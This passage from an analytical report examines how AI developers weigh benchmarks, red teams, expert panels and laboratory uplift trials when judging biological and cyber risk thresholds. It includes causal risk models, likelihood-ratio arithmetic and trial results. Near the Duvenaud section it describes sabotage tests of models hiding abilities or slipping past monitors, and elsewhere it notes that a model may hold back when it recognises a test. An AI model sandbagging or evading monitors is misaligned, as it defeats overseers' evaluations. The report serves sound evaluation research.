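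The table leaves out the benchmark result, which was the most alarming of the four. People who write a safety case want to reach a particular conclusion, so they may overlook evidence against it. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers in its design. A safety case needs a reader who tries to prove it wrong and has the authority to reject it.

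Google DeepMind uses a safety case once a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, to help show that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI's Safeguards Report serves a similar purpose, matching each route to harm with specific protections and evidence that they work. Neither company's framework calls for a safety case when the company concludes that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Wrongly reaching that conclusion may be the more dangerous mistake, because the company can then release the model without the extra safeguards.

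### Discretion and incentives

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Companies that sign the Code agree to evaluate their models, draw on other relevant information, and estimate, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe the harm could be. They must also allow a safety margin and explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for combining conflicting evidence, so a company can judge the evidence as a whole if it documents its reasons.

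OpenAI promises to record its justification and foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This could be valuable if the conditions are specific. For instance, a company might write that its verdict depends on novices being unable to complete a certain laboratory task. A later trial could then show that the verdict needs to change.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that companies still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Regulators also see little of how companies escalate and respond to worrying findings. GovAI's priorities include a standard format for reporting uplift and a specified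 response for each capability threshold. These would make companies easier to hold to account, but would not settle how much weight to give an uplift study relative to a benchmark.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. The scores reflect what companies have written down, and a company may act more carefully than its documents require. But outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping a vague commitment. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which may give companies a reason to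 keep the wording vague, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise only to use its judgement.

The people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, senior leaders appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board may reverse it.

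A company also bears most of the cost of unnecessary safeguards, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm for society, but the company would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a miss. From its own point of view, a miss is then only five times as bad as a false alarm, so the probability of danger at which it should act rises from 2% to about 17%. Critics could object to a published cut-off of 17%, but under holistic judgement the company never has to state one, and its own staff may not realise which cut-off they are using.

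Competition can add to this pressure. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, find that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

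Outside testers can limit a company's discretion if they choose their own methods and publish what they find. SecureBio did both with GPT-6.2 Astra, and its interim findings led OpenAI to fix a weak safeguard before release. But SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving the model and delivering its final report, and OpenAI released Astra four days later. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group consult outside experts but gives those experts no vote on the verdict.

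## Giving each signal its place in a causal model

When a committee weighs the evidence as a whole, outsiders can't check its reasons unless someone writes them down. A developer can show more of its reasoning by building a *causal model*, which lists the steps an attacker must complete and gives the chance of completing each one. Each signal then informs only the step it measures. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a benchmark deserves more weight than a red team, because the benchmark may bear on laboratory work and the red team on planning. For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to start by mapping specific ways to misuse an AI model and finding the stages where the model's help would matter most.

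### Why steps multiply

Suppose someone who wants to make and use a weapon has to plan the project, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and deploy the result. In an invented example, the laboratory work succeeds 5% of the time and each of the other steps 50% of the time. These four probabilities average 0.39, which might suggest that the attacker has a fair chance. But the attacker has to complete every step, so the probability of success is

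0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00625

or about 0.6%. Of 1,000 people who tried, about 500 would finish planning, 250 would obtain the materials, 12 or 13 would complete the laboratory work and 6 would succeed. Averaging makes sense for several estimates of the same probability, but these are the probabilities of different events.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one applies to people who have completed the earlier steps. If the developer estimates each step for attackers in general, the product will usually be too low, because people who complete one step tend to be more skilled and so more likely to complete the next. In the extreme case, everyone capable of the laboratory work could also complete every other step, and 5% would succeed instead of 0.6%.

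The product also shows where an AI model's help would matter most. If the model made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, to 1.25%. If it raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 0.05 to 0.5, the overall chance would rise tenfold. The average of the four probabilities would rise to about 0.5 in both cases, which would hide this difference.

In the table below, each signal from the hypothetical case has a place in this chain. The probabilities are again invented.

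| Step | Success without the AI model | Success with it | Signal that informs the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | Red team |
| Obtaining materials | 0.50 | 0.50 | Expert panel |
| Laboratory work | 0.05 | 0.15 | Benchmarks and uplift study |
| Deployment | 0.50 | 0.50 | Expert panel |
| All four steps | 0.6% | 2.6% | |

The attacker is 4.2 times as likely to succeed with the AI model as without it, because the model makes success 1.4 times as likely in planning and three times as likely in the laboratory. The developer still has to decide whether this counts as significant help under a threshold like CB-1. But a critic can now challenge a particular number, such as the 0.15 for laboratory work, and see how the result would change.

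### A worked model of ransomware

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed the most detailed version of this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, break them into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of what an AI model can do, ask experts what those indicators imply, and combine the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack.

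In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small companies, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the damage such groups would do without useful help from AI. From incident reports and industry surveys, they arrived at 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year. They then divided an attack into steps, including only those whose failure would stop it. Nine of these steps could plausibly fail, and the estimated chances of success ranged from 50% for running malicious code on the victim's systems to 90% for collecting data. The average was 75%, but the product was only 6.4%. With about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, the expected annual loss was

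10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

Murray and colleagues then had to estimate how AI would change these numbers. They consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive evidence, but these are expensive and soon out of date, so they relied on two benchmarks instead. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, they asked experts to imagine that it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that AI model would be to complete a given step. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest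 plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

Finally, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each part of the model from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to produce a range of possible annual losses. Drawing all the values from the same expert each time matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too.

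### What the worked models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. This result was partly an artefact, because the estimates for attackers with AI often had narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average. The explanation offered for the reduction was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers.

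Most of these estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had play five different cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts worked on only the ransomware scenario described above, which took eight weeks and $10,000. In that scenario, the only one where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

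The ranges were also very wide. For the same ransomware scenario, with late-2025 AI models and simulated experts, 90% of the simulated annual losses fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the risk models to compare risks and set priorities.

Such comparisons could help a developer plan its tests. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary of the project, reports that ransomware groups without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights than at moving through the victim's network. With the AI models of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving through the network. A developer might therefore learn more from a new test of how well AI helps attackers with that step than from another test of gaining access rights.

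SaferAI has begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The baseline will be harder to estimate for these, because ransomware attacks are frequent but biological attacks are very rare.

### Updating with likelihood ratios

Sometimes two signals inform the same step, as the benchmarks and the uplift study do in the table above. The developer can then start with a probability of danger and update it with each result, rather than average the signals. Each update multiplies the odds of danger by the result's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the AI model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model isn't. In the earlier example of four yes-or-no tests, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of seven and a reassuring result had a ratio of one third.

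The method can also combine all four signals into one probability that the AI model has crossed the threshold. But it needs likelihood ratios to do this, and the four numbers in the hypothetical case are probabilities. To recover the ratios, the developer has to know each assessor's starting probability. An assessor who ends at 0.30 found the evidence reassuring if they started at 0.50, but worrying if they started at 0.20.

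The arithmetic is easiest with log-odds, because you add them instead of multiplying odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39. Each signal's contribution is its own log-odds minus the starting log-odds.

| | Probability | Contribution if the start was 0.5 | Contribution if the start was 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmarks | 0.85 | +1.73 | +3.12 |
| Red team | 0.40 | −0.41 | +0.98 |
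| Expert panel | 0.30 | −0.85 | +0.54 |
| Uplift study | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.81 |
| Starting log-odds | | 0 | −1.39 |
| Final log-odds (from unrounded figures) | | −1.72 | +2.44 |
| Final probability | | 0.15 | 0.92 |

The same four numbers give 0.15 from a starting probability of 0.5, and 0.92 from a starting probability of 0.2. The lower starting point leads to a higher answer because each assessor's number already includes the starting point. If all four assessors began at 0.2, three of them saw evidence that raised their estimate. Those three include the red team and the panel, whose figures would be reassuring if they had started at 0.5.

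The developer can avoid this ambiguity by asking assessors for likelihood ratios in the first place. If the four ratios were those implied by a starting probability of 0.5, their combined effect would be to divide the odds of danger by about 5.6. A developer who started at 0.5 would still end at 0.15, but one who started at 0.2 would end at 0.04, so a lower starting point would now lead to a lower answer.

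Working out the likelihood ratio can also reveal a badly chosen number. As shown earlier, the uplift study would find no significant difference about two times out of three even if the AI model tripled novices' chance of success. If the model didn't help at all, the study would find none about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 0.67 / 0.95, or 0.7, which would lower a starting probability of 0.5 only to 0.41. The developer treated the result as far more reassuring, lowering the probability to 0.10. With the corrected ratio and the same starting probability of 0.5, the combined probability rises from 0.15 to 0.53.

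All of these totals treat the signals as independent, so any evidence that two signals share counts twice.

### How much a clean test can prove

Likelihood ratios also show how much a developer can learn from a test that finds nothing wrong. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts to get dangerous help from an AI model, and all of them fail. If the model gave such help in 5% of attempts, the probability of this result would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the model never gave such help, the result would be certain. The result is therefore about 169 times as probable if the model never gives dangerous help as it is if the model gives it in 5% of attempts.

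The same result is only weak evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%. An AI model with that rate would complete 100 attempts without a failure about 90% of the time, so the clean result favours safety by only 1.1 to 1. Yet an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting dangerous help at least once.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a general rule. Let p be a worrying failure rate and r × p an acceptable one, where r is less than 1. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds that the AI model has the worrying rate change by a factor of

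[(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]ⁿ

Kaur mostly sets r to one half, so the acceptable AI model fails half as often as the worrying one. This difference is harder to establish than the difference between failing sometimes and never failing. The 100 clean trials would favour a failure rate of 2.5% over one of 5% by only about 13 to 1.

The next table uses the same setting and includes the chance that an AI model with the worrying rate would pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test.

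| Worrying failure rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

A failure that is ten times rarer requires a test about ten times larger. Kaur assumes a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. If so, no fixed set of prompts could shift the odds tenfold for failures as rare as one in 100,000.

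The strength of evidence needed depends on the starting probability and how harmful a mistake would be. With the earlier cut-off of 2%, a developer who starts at 20% would need clean results that favour safety by at least 12.5 to 1. With r at one half, 100 clean trials are just enough if the worrying failure rate is 5%, but the developer needs about 5,000 if that rate is 0.1%.

Kaur also audited eight widely used evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 questions each. Seven are large enough that an AI model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None is large enough to give that assurance for a failure rate of 0.1%, which would take almost 3,000 questions. The suites are worse at comparing AI models. If one AI model failed 1% of the time and another half as often, the chance of detecting the difference would range from 15% to 59%, depending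 on the suite. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each AI model.

The audit assesses only the size of the suites, because Kaur assumed the failure rates and took nothing else from the suites. The suites also measure different things. One checks whether AI models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. A large suite of irrelevant questions would do well in this audit and still reveal little about biological weapons.

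A single failure can be weaker evidence than it seems. At a failure rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly seven to one. Someone following the any-alarm rule would still count that failure as a reason for safeguards. That makes sense if the developer wants to know whether the AI model can produce the dangerous output at all, because one confirmed example is enough to show that it can, but it makes less sense if the developer wants to know how often the model does so.

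Kaur's formula also applies to red-teaming, but an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. That trial can still be valuable. Suppose a red team would obtain a complete plan from 90% of dangerous AI models and only 10% of safe ones. A single failure to get a plan then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the team would succeed with 85% of safe models too, the same failure divides those odds by only 1.5.

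To know these rates, a developer needs a *positive control*, an AI model that it already knows to have the dangerous capability. If the red team can't get a complete plan from the control either, its failure with the new AI model is almost no evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Kaur notes that companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. Even a good control can mislead if the new AI model recognises the test and holds back while the control doesn't.

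### Invented precision

Critics of causal models can fairly object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more exact than it is. If the estimate for each of the nine uncertain steps in the ransomware model were 10% too high, the product would be 2.4 times what it should be. Some of the estimates are also weakly supported. The researchers had no good benchmark for ransom negotiations, so they used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files.

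SaferAI replies that nuclear safety went through the same stage. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. It drew intense criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures on which regulators had concentrated, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such faults. An imperfect model can therefore help find weak points long before anyone should trust its estimate of the total risk. SaferAI has not yet compared its own models with data on real attacks.

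### Missing pathways

A causal model covers only the routes its builders thought of. Engineers often add a *leak term*, an allowance for success by some other route, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Even a small leak can add more to the estimate than all the modeled routes together. In the weapon example without AI, the four steps give a 0.6% chance of success. If there were also a 2% chance of success by a route nobody had considered, the true figure would be about 2.6%, the same as the figure with AI in the earlier table. Leaving out a route always makes the estimate too low, which is a particular problem for a developer who wants to show that an AI model has not crossed a threshold.

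Other omissions can push the estimate either way. SaferAI's models assume that defenders don't respond as attacks improve, which may overstate the damage. The models also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although more criminals would probably join if attacks became more profitable.

### Dependence on experts

Experts supply most of the numbers, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One of them estimated a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however difficult the benchmark task was.

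In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader named Fabien argued that experts would do better to estimate the total harm directly, because they could then consider everything they know about an AI model, including how attackers and defenders might react. Fabien added that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the causal model that connects the steps to the total, and multiplying their answers hides that disagreement.

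SaferAI answered that narrow questions are easier to reason about and make it more likely that the experts all have the same scenario in mind. It cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved experts' estimates, but conceded that errors in recombining the parts might cancel the benefit. It hopes to collect both kinds of estimate in future. A developer could ask its own panel for the probability of each step and, separately, for the overall probability. If the overall figure is much higher than the product of the step probabilities, the experts may have thought of a route that the causal model leaves out.

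### Duvenaud's attempt to combine thresholds

The computer scientist David Duvenaud worked with a team at Anthropic that ran into similar difficulties. In his short talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), he explains that the team wanted to show that an AI model would not be dangerous under a wide range of conditions. The team considered treating a model as a hacking risk only if it reached certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering. But combining these levels "became really a big mess", and the team felt that it couldn't defend the result.

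An invented example shows one reason this is hard. Suppose an attack requires both planning and hacking. One AI model gives an attacker a 0.9 chance of success at planning and 0.2 at hacking, while another gives 0.45 and 0.4. Both give an overall chance of 0.18, but a rule that requires at least 0.4 on each skill would flag only the second model. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this inconsistency, but it requires the developer to turn test scores into probabilities, and Duvenaud's team had no convincing way to connect its test results to real attacks.

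After months of work, the team instead built four tests of sabotage, which measured whether an AI model could lead a person to a bad decision, insert faults into software, hide its abilities, or let bad behaviour past a monitoring system. The settings were fairly realistic, and in the first two tests an overseer looked for suspicious behaviour. The team measured what happened in single interactions, simulated hundreds of thousands of them over a year of use, and worked backwards to a threshold. This is still a causal model, but the chain is shorter and the team could measure more of it directly.

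Duvenaud considered this a step in the right direction, but said it still didn't show exactly where to set the thresholds. The team also kept asking whether it was measuring the hard part of an attack. Colleagues had suggested that the hard part might be waiting for the right moment, or predicting what would look suspicious. If so, an AI model could do well on every test and still fail at the step that mattered most.

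## Whether the signals measure the same thing

Forecast-combination theory deals with several forecasts of one quantity. Bates and Granger's forecasts were all of airline passenger numbers, so an error in one could offset an error in another. A virology quiz, a red-team report and a laboratory trial each measure something different. The quiz measures what a model knows, the red team the best help specialists can get from it, and the trial what people manage to do with it.

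The five answers differ first on whether the signals measure the same thing. A developer who averages signals, weighted or not, treats them as rough measurements of the same thing, while one who builds a causal model assigns them to different steps because they measure different things. The choice matters a great deal unless the model's knowledge, the help it gives and human success rise together. Until 2026, there was hardly any evidence from real laboratories on whether they do, because the few published trials were short or had ten participants or fewer.

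### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

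The participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

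The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
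| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| A typical task, from all five combined | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

None of the differences in the first six rows is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, where 69% of people succeeded with language models and 55% without. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% and 63%), but this comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out. The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers chose after the trial because so few people had finished the harder tasks. It gives an 86% probability that the language models helped at least a little.

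Counting only finished tasks also hides partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without them on 21 of those steps, and it finished cell culture about six days sooner.

The trial was less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the results surprised many experts, who had expected a larger effect.

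### The same models on the Virology Capabilities Test

The models in the trial scored higher than specialists on a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists VCT scores of 44% for OpenAI's o3, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for o4-mini. Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last week, scored 43%. Human virologists average about 22%. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

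*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how models with such high scores could make so little difference. In this second study, novices with access to a similar set of models answered VCT questions instead of working in a laboratory. The study is part of the research behind the fourfold improvement on knowledge tasks mentioned earlier.

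| Who did the work | Result |
|---|---:|
| o3 alone, VCT | 44% |
| Novices with models, VCT | 28% |
| Virologists without models, VCT | 22% |
| Novices with internet only, VCT | 5% |
| Novices with models, three core laboratory tasks | 5% |
| Novices with internet only, three core laboratory tasks | 7% |

Novices' VCT scores rose more than fivefold when they used models, and exceeded virologists' scores. That improvement is well outside the intervals for the core laboratory tasks and for a typical task, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies. However, the ten people who answered the VCT and five other question sets in the written study had no scientific background, while most of the laboratory participants were studying science or engineering.

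Even before any laboratory work, novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. On most of the written tests, models working alone did better than novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues also set one long virology exercise in which both groups received the key published paper. The group with models scored 53% and the group without them 58%, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed the need to search for the right source. If they are right, much of the improvement on written tests comes from finding information, which is only a small part of laboratory work.

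The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes VCT as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability." The developer also ran only the questions without images, so Beam's score isn't directly comparable with a score on the full test.

VCT could still be a useful predictor if models with higher scores gave novices more help in the laboratory. Testing this would require both a VCT score and a laboratory trial for each of several models. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues switched freely between models, so it provides roughly one data point, which isn't enough to show how scores relate to help in the laboratory.

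### The written-protocol trial of Claude Mythos Preview

Most developers use written plans as a substitute for laboratory work. In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no experience with biological weapons had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself.

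Graders scored the protocols out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, and those written with Opus 4.6 had 6.6. Protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0. The best protocol from a participant with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so nobody produced a protocol that would work as written. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that average scores ranged from 27% of the available points for people with only the internet to 68% for Mythos Preview working alone.

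Those two measures could easily lead to different verdicts, because points add up while the critical steps must all succeed. A protocol with 4.3 critical failures doesn't work, even though it has passed about three quarters of the essential checks. Yet a rise from 27% to 68% looks like a large increase in danger.

Anthropic's other tests of the same model measured different things again. For each, the company had chosen a result that it would consider notable.

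| Test | What it measures | Result | Notable result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VCT | The model's own answers | 57% | At least 22% |
| Two long virology tasks | The model's own work on a computer | 81% and 94% | Above 80% |
| Red team of more than a dozen experts | Help to specialists, rated from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | Median of at least 2 |
| Written-protocol trial | Plans by biologists using the model | 4.3 critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 |

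The first three results are notable and the last isn't, but all four are consistent with a model that knows the literature well and saves experts time, yet can't get a biologist to a working plan. The red team found much the same strengths and weaknesses. Its members found the model very good at summarising research across fields, but criticised it for overcomplicated designs and for stating guesses as confidently as established facts. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one of them cautioned that this might be because people don't notice errors outside their own field.

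The protocol trial is also a small check on VCT as a predictor. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored about 48% on VCT, but protocols written with them averaged 5.6 and 6.6 critical failures, respectively. Mythos Preview scored higher on VCT, and protocols written with it had fewer critical failures. This is weak support for VCT, because the trial compared only three models and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three.

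### Why plans and laboratory work can disagree

A good written protocol can still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic warns that a "protocol-to-execution gap" would remain even with a perfect score, because the work is difficult even for experts. A protocol doesn't show whether its author can keep samples clean, notice that something looks wrong, or repeat a delicate step reliably. Studies may also test different kinds of people. Anthropic's participants were trained biologists, so their protocols are weak evidence of what an undergraduate could achieve.

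A written test can also understate what someone could do in a laboratory. A critical mistake in a written protocol stays there, but someone in a laboratory may see that a step has failed, look for the reason and try again. The novices in the 2025 trial had unlimited attempts and could watch videos of the techniques, and five of them completed the core tasks without a language model.

Written trials also have a statistical advantage, because every participant submits something that graders can score. In the laboratory trial, only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, and the main comparison depended on those nine. A written trial might therefore detect an improvement that a laboratory trial of the same size would miss, even if the improvement were equally large in both.

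### Does the benchmark overstate the danger?

One explanation for the gap between VCT and the laboratory results is that VCT overstates how much models help. Specialists wrote its questions and knew which details to include. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. In their trial, people with language models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

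The difficulty may not be limited to novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The trial doesn't fit well with the common explanation for this, *tacit knowledge*, which is the practical skill that people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on such skill, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and it was the task on which language models came closest to providing a significant benefit. Models seemed to help least with cloning, where they had to analyse sequences and recommend the right materials, and often got this wrong. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the others, but were no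 quicker to request the right ones.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. So VCT scores seem to have overstated the quality of the advice novices received, apart from whether they had the practical skill to follow it.

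### Does the trial understate it?

The other explanation is that the trial missed help that the models could have given. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. More training might have helped, although heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. That comparison is weak evidence, because struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

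The trial's length may also have mattered. The sessions add up to 156 hours, while a determined attacker could continue for months. The group with models was ahead at nearly every step, so some of its members might have finished in a longer trial. They might also have stopped at the same hard step as everyone else, and we can't tell which from the data.

For a developer testing a new model, the biggest problem with the trial is that its participants mostly used older ones. They did most of their work with models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, including the right materials in a case where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The trial's results came out in February 2026, and two months later Anthropic reported that Mythos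 Preview scored 13 points higher than o3 on the VCT.

Better knowledge may not produce equally large gains in practice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents which experiment to run next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 interpreted the earlier experiments well, but their choices met only about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. However, the criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but reasonable choice.

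The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. This probably raised the success rate in both groups, but it could have made the models' measured benefit too high or too low. For instance, a model might be especially useful for setting up a laboratory, which the trial didn't test.

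On this evidence, VCT overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help novices in a laboratory. The fivefold gain on paper is far from the laboratory results, and the wrong advice in the transcripts is a plausible reason for the gap. But the trial is poor evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe. A developer with only these two signals for a new model should expect the true level of help to lie between them, but would need a new trial to find out where.

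### When averaging unlike measures is defensible

Averaging the raw results doesn't make sense. For Mythos Preview, it would mean combining a 57% test score, a red-team rating of 2 out of 4 and 4.3 critical failures. The average would change if the red team had used a scale from 0 to 100, and a more dangerous model would have a higher test score and rating but fewer critical failures.

Averaging can make sense if the signals meet two conditions. First, a more dangerous model must tend to get a more alarming result on each signal. A count of critical failures meets this condition once the developer reverses it, so that fewer failures give a higher score. A saturated benchmark doesn't, because its scores have stopped rising. In 2025 Epoch AI found that VCT was not yet saturated.

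Second, the developer must convert every result to the same scale before averaging. The natural scale is the answer to one question: given this result alone, how probable is it that the model has crossed the threshold? If C means that the model has crossed it and xᵢ is the result of signal i, the number to average is

pᵢ = P(C | xᵢ)

These numbers all estimate the probability of one event, so the arguments for averaging apply to them again, within the limits described earlier.

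Even a laboratory trial's result has to be converted into an estimate of real-world risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a repeat of the 2025 trial found that language models made novices five times as successful. They thought the chance of an outbreak would only double.

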